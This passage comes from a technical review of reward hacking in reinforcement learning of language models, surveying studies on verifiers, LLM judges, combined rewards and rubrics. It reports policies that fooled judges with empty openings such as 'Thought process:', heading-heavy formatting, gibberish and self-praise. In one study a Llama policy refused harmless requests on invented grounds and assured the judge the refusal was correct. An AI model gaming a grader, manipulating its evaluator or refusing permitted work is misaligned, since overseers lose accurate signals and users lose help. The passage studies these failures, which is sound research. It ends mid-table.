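### What audits add

The reward curve in that experiment would have looked like success. Moya and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They compare two hypothetical training runs with the same verifier and random choices. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the policies and the training records are identical. No program that uses only those records can tell the two runs apart, or guarantee a reduction in accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. A penalty for drift can't guarantee this either.

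The proof doesn't rule out using outside knowledge to find errors. A pharmacist who reads answer C in the training log can see that it is wrong from knowing something about the task that the verifier doesn't measure.

An audit supplies such knowledge by finding out whether an accepted response is actually correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to change the weight update. Let u be the direction that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest, and v the direction that makes the audited errors more likely. The corrected update is

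u − λ(v − ((u·v)/(u·u))u)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The part in the outer brackets is v without any component along u. Moving against it leaves the acceptance rate rising at the same speed for the moment, so whatever probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. This assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that the audits are accurate and cover the errors well enough. λ must also be large enough to outweigh the reward's push towards the errors.

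In the digit task, 97.2% of answers were correct when Moya and colleagues audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them. The difference may be small partly because the task was simple, with only one planted shortcut that a few audits are enough to find.

Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of using the perfect verifier on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten mostly rescued the policies that had levelled off, including the one rewarded for "Certainly". Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

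Both experiments used a program that had the correct answers, and open-ended tasks have no such program. If the verifier accepted half of all responses in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1's, auditing a quarter of those would mean about 670,000 audits. People couldn't do that many by hand, so the auditor would probably be another language model, which would also make errors.

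## How trained models exploit judges

A language model judge makes some random errors, but it also overrates certain wording and layouts, which a policy can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues planted such a weakness by making a verifier accept any response containing "python". During ordinary training, policies have also found weaknesses that nobody planted.

### How a bias spreads

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

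score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias is what the judge adds or subtracts for features that don't affect the response's quality. The noise is the variation between calls, which averages out to zero whatever the policy writes. Quality usually rises slowly because the policy has to learn to answer many different questions, but bias can rise quickly because the same heading or phrase may earn extra points on every prompt. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias while true quality stays level or falls.

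Suppose eight answers to the sleeping-tablet question are equally good, and the judge gives an extra half point to the only one with a heading. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get for three extra points. If the answers also differ in quality, a point of bias counts as much as a point of quality. A heading helps answer C, which says the combination is "not dangerous", as much as it helps an answer with a correct warning.

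The policy must produce the feature by chance before GRPO can reinforce it, so growth is slow at first. If one response in 1,000 has the feature, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain an example. At one in 100, the share is 8%, and at one in ten, it is 57%. The feature spreads faster as more groups contain it, so a reward curve can stay flat for hundreds of steps and then climb steeply. Growth stops when every response has the feature, because GRPO cancels a bonus that the whole group receives.

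### A formatting style that GPT-4o overrated

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a curve of this kind, which appeared by accident in one of 16 GRPO runs. The runs combined four models with four reward mixtures. In 12 of them, GPT-4o provided some or all of the reward by comparing the policy's answers to factual questions from HotpotQA with reference answers.

The unusual run trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. Su also had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers. Over the next few hundred steps, that share rose to about 95%, and the share for HotpotQA rose from about 30% to 95%.

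To see whether the answers had improved, Su searched 150 SimpleQA responses from the end of training for the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. Of the responses that GPT-4o accepted, 85% did not contain it. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, but its table shows that it is a share of all of them. The post also doesn't explain why GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of this sample when the training curve reached 95%.)

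The policy had changed its layout, writing longer answers with headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented background section. Su graded the same SimpleQA responses five times, and GPT-4o accepted between 32% and 34% each time. At least 95% of responses got the same grade in all five rounds, so averaging repeated calls would not have removed the error.

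Su then prompted GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to responses from other models without changing their answers. Acceptance of the untrained model's SimpleQA responses rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the rewriting. This suggests that the bias was present before training and that the policy learned to exploit it. However, a rewriting model might correct some wrong answers, and Su reports no check for that.

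When GPT-5 rewrote the exploited policy's responses, their acceptance fell by 1.3 points on SimpleQA and 5.3 on HotpotQA. Su concludes that the policy had already settled on a style close to the judge's preference. But GPT-4o's rewriting raised acceptance on SimpleQA by 10 points, so there was room for further exploitation.

Su replaced the long grading prompt and its many worked examples with a five-line prompt asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. The problem has not reappeared since, across many runs. This is only weak evidence for short prompts, because 11 of the 12 runs with the original judge also showed no such jump.

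A coherence judge might be even more prone to this bias, because headings and bullets make a text look organised, and coherence is usually defined partly as good organisation.

### Biases planted on purpose

When reward hacking arises by accident, nobody knows exactly when it began or what the responses would have scored without the judge's bias. Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL to measure both. A judge, Qwen3.5-27B, first scores each response against a rubric. The same model then checks the response for one chosen feature and adds 0.5 points if it is present. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the rubric score separately as the "clean" reward. The clean reward excludes the planted bias but may still contain the judge's own biases.

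They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. In each run, they planted one of four biases:

- **Lexical:** a bonus for specific words.
- **Format:** a bonus for a particular structure.
- **Tone:** a bonus for phrases of blessing.
- **Self-praise:** a bonus for responses that commend themselves.

They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the total had pulled away from the clean reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. The exact step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result:

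| Planted bias | Onset, VerInstruct | Odds ratio | Onset, HealthBench | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Step 116 | 1.09 | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Tone | No hacking | – | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | No hacking | – |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | Step 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good response had the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good responses as in poor ones.

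Within each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Training reinforces good answers, which helps a feature that accompanies them spread and slows one that accompanies poor answers. The evidence is limited because each dataset had only three hacked runs, but the order would match in both datasets by chance only one time in 36. Wang and colleagues report that the pattern also held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

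They suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the available time. If so, a run without hacking doesn't show that the judge is unbiased, because longer training or a different policy might still reveal the bias.

Once hacking began, the feature spread quickly in every case except format on VerInstruct. A policy can exploit a judge's bias only as fast as it learns to produce the feature the judge rewards, and Wang and colleagues attribute the exception to the format being harder to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded with the format in 66% of attempts and with the others in at least 95%.

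The hacked policies scored lower on tests of the skills that training was meant to improve:

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | – |
| Tone bias | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear but lowered scores the most on both tests. On HealthBench, the policies trained with lexical and tone bias still scored slightly higher than the untrained model, but lower than the policy trained without a planted bias.

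Some of the losses disappeared on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests. The VerInstruct policy trained with self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also favors the habits the policy had learned. A judge-based test can therefore miss damage that another kind of test detects.

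CHERRL shows how a bias spreads, but not how often natural biases cause this much harm. All the runs used a 4-billion-parameter policy. The bonus was also large, at 0.5, and a clean score only had to exceed 0.5 to count as a good response.

### A more accurate verifier and a classifier

*From Accuracy to Robustness* describes natural errors that grew worse after the researchers tried to improve a verifier. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecked answers in their hybrid reward. On answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

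They then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions to provide a reference reward. The two rewards agreed for about 450 steps. After that, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's reward fell, and the policy's accuracy on mathematics tests collapsed. The policy had learned to give a single symbol or a long string of gibberish as its answer.

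Its best checkpoint, from before the collapse, averaged 55.6% on the mathematics tests. The hybrid with the original small model averaged 57.3%, and the rules alone averaged 55.0%. A developer who had compared the two small models only on a fixed set of answers would have chosen the one that gave worse results in training.

The researchers next tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The table gives the share of such answers that a verifier accepted, for three of the kinds:

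| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original small model, 1.5 billion | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Fine-tuned small model, 1.5 billion | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Fine-tuning made the small judge model easier to fool with symbols and misleading openings, but harder to fool with gibberish. The original judge also accepted more than a fifth of each kind of input, yet the policy trained against it hadn't exploited this. The researchers suspect the policy was too weak to find these errors.

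The most robust verifier, xVerify-3B, is a classifier that returns a verdict without writing any reasoning first. When the researchers used it to train a policy, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy's score on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% with no late collapse. To explain the verifier's robustness, they suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict, and that training on verdicts alone may teach a model to ignore style.

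This result is promising, but it comes from one run, and xVerify-3B differs from the fine-tuned small model in more than its output. It is twice as large, was trained on different data and was more accurate from the start. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision was 90% and its recall was 78%.

A judge that returns only a score, without written reasoning, can also be fooled. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark scored specially optimised gibberish above GPT-5's answers in at least 97.6% of cases. They searched for such text deliberately, and ordinary training might never produce it.

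### Accepting answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and answered yes or no. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

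The researchers then tested ten empty responses on several judges, using five sets of questions. Some were generic openings, and others were just a punctuation mark or a blank space. Every acceptance was an error:

| Judge | Accepted on average | Highest rate for one response and question set | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
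| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa on ordinary responses. By that measure, Qwen2.5-72B was a better judge than Qwen2.5-7B, although it accepted five times as many empty responses. An ordinary test set contains few responses that are just a colon, so it can't reveal this weakness. But during training, the policy can produce such a response by chance, and rewarding it then makes it common.

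These judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may reject all ten responses, though that wouldn't show that they have no similar weaknesses.

### Larger judges

A larger judge usually agrees better with people, but it isn't always harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with human judgments barely more often than chance. Among the judges accurate enough to be useful, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted the fewest empty responses, and those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more.

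*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes the weakness to judges solving the question themselves instead of grading the response, and says this tendency is stronger in larger models. One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. When they removed the question and left only the reference answer and the response, the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions. They recommend leaving out the question for mathematics, but many other tasks can't be judged without it.

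The prompt may also explain why *From Accuracy to Robustness* found the same 72-billion-parameter model almost impossible to fool. That study appears to have left the question out of the prompt for judges it hadn't fine-tuned. It also used different worthless answers, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a judge's robustness depends on its instructions as well as its size, so a developer needs to test the two together.

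In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, larger judges delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. The researchers fine-tuned four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict scores from 0 to 9 given by the much larger gpt-oss-120b. They used each judge to train three policies. Policies trained with larger judges generally reached a higher peak score from gpt-oss-120b before declining. By the end of training, every policy showed severe reward hacking, and most received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Neither adding a penalty for drift nor giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented the hacking.

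### Judges that reason before scoring

Asking a judge to reason step by step doesn't reliably stop it from accepting empty responses. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller judge's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. A judge that works through the problem may reach the reference answer itself and credit the response with it, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

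Those judges were ordinary models instructed to reason. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b also included judges specially trained to reason. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to make their scores match those of gpt-oss-120b.

At first, policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges appeared to perform very well, because their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose along with their scores from the training judge. This happened even though the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less (0.86) than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did (0.88).

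The policies' scores from the judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy after this jump and found that it consistently refused harmless requests on invented grounds, then added text assuring the judge that the refusal was correct. The judge's prompt already included rules against manipulation, and further changes aimed at this strategy didn't stop the judge from giving it high scores.

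The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the hard-prompts section. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model.

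In another run, the reasoning judge compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. The resulting Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, almost equal to o3 on both. Its outputs included invented user requirements. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the request, which favoured the policy's response over the competing one.

A developer who checked the training reward against gpt-oss-120b would have seen both scores rise and missed the reward hacking. A further check with GPT-4.1 would not have revealed it either. A reference reward can detect hacking only if it doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses.

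The reasoning judges may have acquired those weaknesses from gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without having them imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, policies trained against those judges fooled them but scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b. Judges that imitated longer reasoning, averaging 982 tokens instead of 43, produced policies that scored higher with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers take this as evidence that detailed supervision makes a judge more effective. But a judge that copies a larger model's reasoning may also copy its mistakes, and text that fools one would then be likely to fool the other.

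### Training judges on bad answers

Zhao and colleagues tried to make a judge less vulnerable to empty responses by adding counterexamples to its training data. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restated the task without solving it, and labelled it wrong. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples.

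The new judge accepted the ten empty responses only 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them had appeared in the added data. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it hadn't become robust by rejecting everything.

The added examples account for only part of the improvement. Another verifier, trained from the same model on only the original 160,000 examples, accepted 1.1% of empty responses, compared with 12.6% before any fine-tuning. The added examples made a larger difference in the worst case, lowering acceptance for the most successful combination of empty response and question set from 11.5% to 2.9%.

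The small mathematics verifier, by contrast, became easier to exploit after fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and data, and Zhao and colleagues tested a fixed list of responses, whereas a policy in training keeps generating new ones. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that strings found by automated search fooled six open-weight judges considerably more often than Zhao and colleagues' list did.

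Counterexamples work best against exploits that someone has already found. During training, a developer can collect new counterexamples from the policy's high-scoring responses, retrain the judge on them and resume training the policy. But someone has to recognise that those responses are bad. In the gpt-oss-120b experiments, the researchers discovered the invented refusals by reading the outputs.

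## Combining checks: weights, gates and rubrics

The keyword check for "dangerous" rewards B, the string of warning words, while a coherence judge would mark B down. Joining the two checks therefore looks like an easy repair. Let k be the result of the keyword check (1 or 0) and c the coherence score out of 10. A developer could pay:

- the sum, k + c/10
- the product, k × c/10
- a gated reward, which is k if c is at least 5 and 0 otherwise

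Suppose the judge gives A a 9, B a 3, C a 9 and D an 8. The table shows each answer's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets:

| Answer | k | c | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, without the word) | 0 | 9 | 0.9 (−1.43) | 0 (−1.36) | 0 (−1.00) |
| B (string of warning words) | 1 | 3 | 1.3 (−0.43) | 0.3 (−0.54) | 0 (−1.00) |
| C ("not dangerous") | 1 | 9 | 1.9 (+1.06) | 0.9 (+1.09) | 1 (+1.00) |
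| D (correct, with the word) | 1 | 8 | 1.8 (+0.81) | 0.8 (+0.82) | 1 (+1.00) |

All three designs stop GRPO from reinforcing B. But C, the false answer, does at least as well as D in every version, and A never beats B. C's advantage also rises from +0.58 under the keyword check alone to about +1 under the combined designs, because B no longer shares the top score.

Doubling the weight on coherence in the sum puts A ahead of B, with scores of 1.8 and 1.6. But no weights can put D ahead of C, because both contain the keyword and C has the higher coherence score. Any formula that never lowers the reward when one of the scores rises will rank C at least as high as D. Combining the checks also can't test whether an answer is true, because neither check does.

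The choice of formula matters when the parts catch different errors. With a sum, a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. With a product or a gate, one part can cancel the reward from the other. If both parts are pass-or-fail checks, a product or a gate rewards a response only when both accept it, which reduces false positives but adds false negatives. The hybrid mathematics verifier rewards a response if either check accepts it, which reduces false negatives but adds false positives.

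Vetoes can also remove the training signal. If no response in a group contains "dangerous", the product and the gate give every response 0, while the sum still rewards coherence. Once every response contains the word and scores at least 5, the gate gives them all 1 and training stops, while the product still rewards coherence. The gate is the most sensitive to a noisy judge, because a response whose score drops from 5 to 4 loses its whole reward under the gate but only 0.1 under the sum.

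### How one reward drowns another

When a developer adds rewards together before GRPO normalizes them, each reward's influence depends on how much it varies within the group. Suppose half of the responses in a group contain "dangerous", and half score 8 for coherence and half score 7. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the keyword reward and 0.05 for the coherence reward, c/10. The keyword reward therefore has ten times the influence, even though each reward can contribute up to one point.

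The balance then shifts during training, even though the developer hasn't changed any weights. Once every response contains the word, only the coherence score still varies, so the policy learns only from differences in coherence. Dividing by the standard deviation makes even small differences count as much as large ones would.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that normalizing the sum of the rewards also discards information. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (dividing by one less than the group size in the standard deviation). The advantages are the same if the better response earns both rewards.

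Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies each result by its weight and adds them. In the example, this gives a response that earns both rewards +1.41 instead of +0.71. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

The paper's second example doesn't work. With three responses, one reward might be 1, 1, 0 and the other 0, 0, 1, so every response has the same total. GRPO learns nothing from this group, and the paper says GDPO would learn something. But the second reward is always one minus the first, so with equal weights their normalized values cancel and GDPO's advantages are zero too.

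For the four answers about sleeping tablets, GDPO's totals before rescaling are −1.03 for A, −1.13 for B, +1.28 for C and +0.88 for D. A now ranks just above B, but C still ranks first.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of responses in the correct format was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, accuracy was 29.3% and no response had the correct format.

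Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, keeps the keyword check from overwhelming the judge's scores, but it also amplifies noise in those scores. The experiments couldn't reveal this drawback because their rewards all came from programs. Suppose four of eight responses contain the keyword, and the judge gives every response a 7 for coherence except for a stray 8 on one without the keyword. With the sum k + c/10, that response gets an advantage of −0.84. With GDPO, the keyword part contributes −1 and the coherence part +2.65, for a total of +1.65, compared with +0.62 for the responses that contain the keyword.

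### Paying for the easy part only when the hard part succeeds

A policy can still maximize the easier reward first when rewards are normalized separately. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With either algorithm, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy later recovered, more fully with GDPO.

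They then tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model put correctness first. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the constraint. A gate worked better, at least with GDPO. It paid the length reward only when the answer was also correct. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Length reward goes to | Algorithm | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
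|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short and correct responses | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Short and correct responses | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model. On AIME, its lead over GDPO without the gate amounts to between one and two of the test's 30 problems. On the other four mathematics tests, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

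For the sleeping-tablet question, the equivalent gate would reward coherence only when the answer gives a correct warning. This requires a check that can distinguish D from C.

### Rubrics as many small checks

A rubric can include that check. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is

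r = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is a criterion's weight and m is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 if not. They phrase pitfalls positively, so a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake. A rubric for the sleeping-tablet question might be:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination is unsafe | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
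| Explains the effect on breathing | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids calling any amount of alcohol safe | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **0.31** | **0** | **0.90** |

Both correct warnings now score higher than the word list, and the dangerous answer ranks last, with an advantage of −1.36. B gets 0.31 because it doesn't mention amounts. The improvement comes from asking about the content of the warning, and reweighting a poor set of questions wouldn't have produced it.

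Someone has to write those questions for each prompt, because generic ones are less effective. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy using the same list for every prompt, with items such as whether the response is concise, and it performed worse than the policies trained with prompt-specific rubrics. Asking a judge for a coherence score also amounts to using a generic rubric, with only one item.

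The study's best-known figures are relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both came from having the judge read the whole rubric and then give a single rating, and both are measured against a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer. The weighted formula did less well overall, and the researchers found fixed weights hard to tune, although they make the reward easier to inspect.

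In a separate experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric, written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric, written by people | 34.8% |
| Rating with a rubric, written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

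Compared with the plain rating, a reference answer alone added 7.8 points and a rubric written without a reference added 8.1, so each achieved about two-thirds of the largest gain. The paper calls the rubric's lead significant, although it is only 0.3 points. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so some of the gain there may reflect biases in its grading. This concern applies less to the multiple-choice results.

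### When the judge marks the rubric wrongly

A rubric still relies on a judge but splits its assessment into several smaller decisions, and a policy can learn to exploit errors in any of them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this exploitation develops. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical questions and, in separate runs, on science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

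For reference, they used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's responses, they compared each training judge with the panel's majority:

| Judge | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science | Wrongly rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

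Every 25 steps, the researchers scored responses to 300 test prompts and identified the criteria that the training judge accepted but hadn't accepted at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

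Not all of these wrong credits show that the policy learned a trick. A judge can reverse its verdict on a criterion by chance from one check to the next, and such reversals count as new credits. The share of wrong credits can also rise because the policy has already met the criteria it can actually meet, which leaves fewer correct new credits. But the panel's reward levelled off while the weak judge's kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

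Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits, and sorted them into three kinds:

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the response supplies only some of them. An answer that warns against drinking but gives no reason might pass "warns against drinking and explains why".
- **Reading in what isn't there (34.6%).** The judge infers a statement that the response never makes. "This can be fatal" might pass a criterion that asks for the effect on breathing.
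- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The response is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point. Even B might pass "warns that the combination is unsafe", since it contains suitable words.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The grading prompt told the judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, so the high rate of partial credit wasn't due to a missing instruction. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent more of these errors. The judges also marked the whole rubric in one call, a practice that made a small judge more lenient in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of judge instructions.

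### When the rubric leaves things out

The strong judge's low error rate didn't ensure better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model to the medical model trained with that judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

The panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five qualities, without a rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, overall quality by 1.02 and factual correctness by 0.85. In science, the model trained with the strong judge came closer to the original, but the panel still preferred it on only 37.6% of prompts when judging without rubrics.

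Rubrics mostly list things that a good answer should contain. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding something bad or on the judge checking whether a claim was true. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

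Such a rubric favours long answers. A new response, F, might read: "This is dangerous, as both slow your breathing. Ask your pharmacist. Strong coffee will cancel the effect." The example rubric gives it full marks, above A and D, because no criterion mentions coffee. A worried user might believe the last sentence and have a drink.

An extra sentence generally raises the reward if it satisfies a new criterion. It lowers the reward only if it contains a fault that the rubric names, and nobody can list every fault in advance. Suppose each extra sentence has a 10% chance of satisfying a new criterion and a 30% chance of containing an error, but the rubric covers only one error in ten. If the criteria have equal weights, the sentence gains 0.10 on average and loses 0.03, so the policy can increase its expected reward by writing more.

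The trained models did write longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, since they didn't train with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the answers became shorter. They also ran each configuration only once and used language models instead of doctors to compare the trained and original models. Asking for a separate conciseness rating may have made the panel harsher on long answers.

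By their count, 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics rewards presence, so a policy can raise its score by including more material, even if readers would prefer a shorter and more accurate answer. This limits what HealthBench scores can show about the gains reported by Gunjal and colleagues and about several of the proposed repairs.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method for finding missing criteria before the policy exploits their absence. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the response no longer gets full marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the valid criteria. This can repeat for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric about the capital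 of France gave full marks to a response that named Paris but placed it in Asia. An attack like Response F could expose the gap in the sleeping-tablet rubric.

On pairs of good and bad responses, rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question ranked the good response higher in 70.1% of cases, and RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses that weren't deliberately flawed. On one set of tests, the rubrics grew only slightly, from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

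The strongest competitor, at 74.0%, was Chasing the Tail, an earlier method that refines criteria by comparing available responses. Its name refers to the highest-scoring responses, where reward errors are most serious. It can find a defect only if one of the available responses contains it, whereas RubricArmor deliberately writes defective responses.

The researchers then used each kind of rubric to train three policies with GRPO on 2,000 user queries. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred their answers on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length:

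| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
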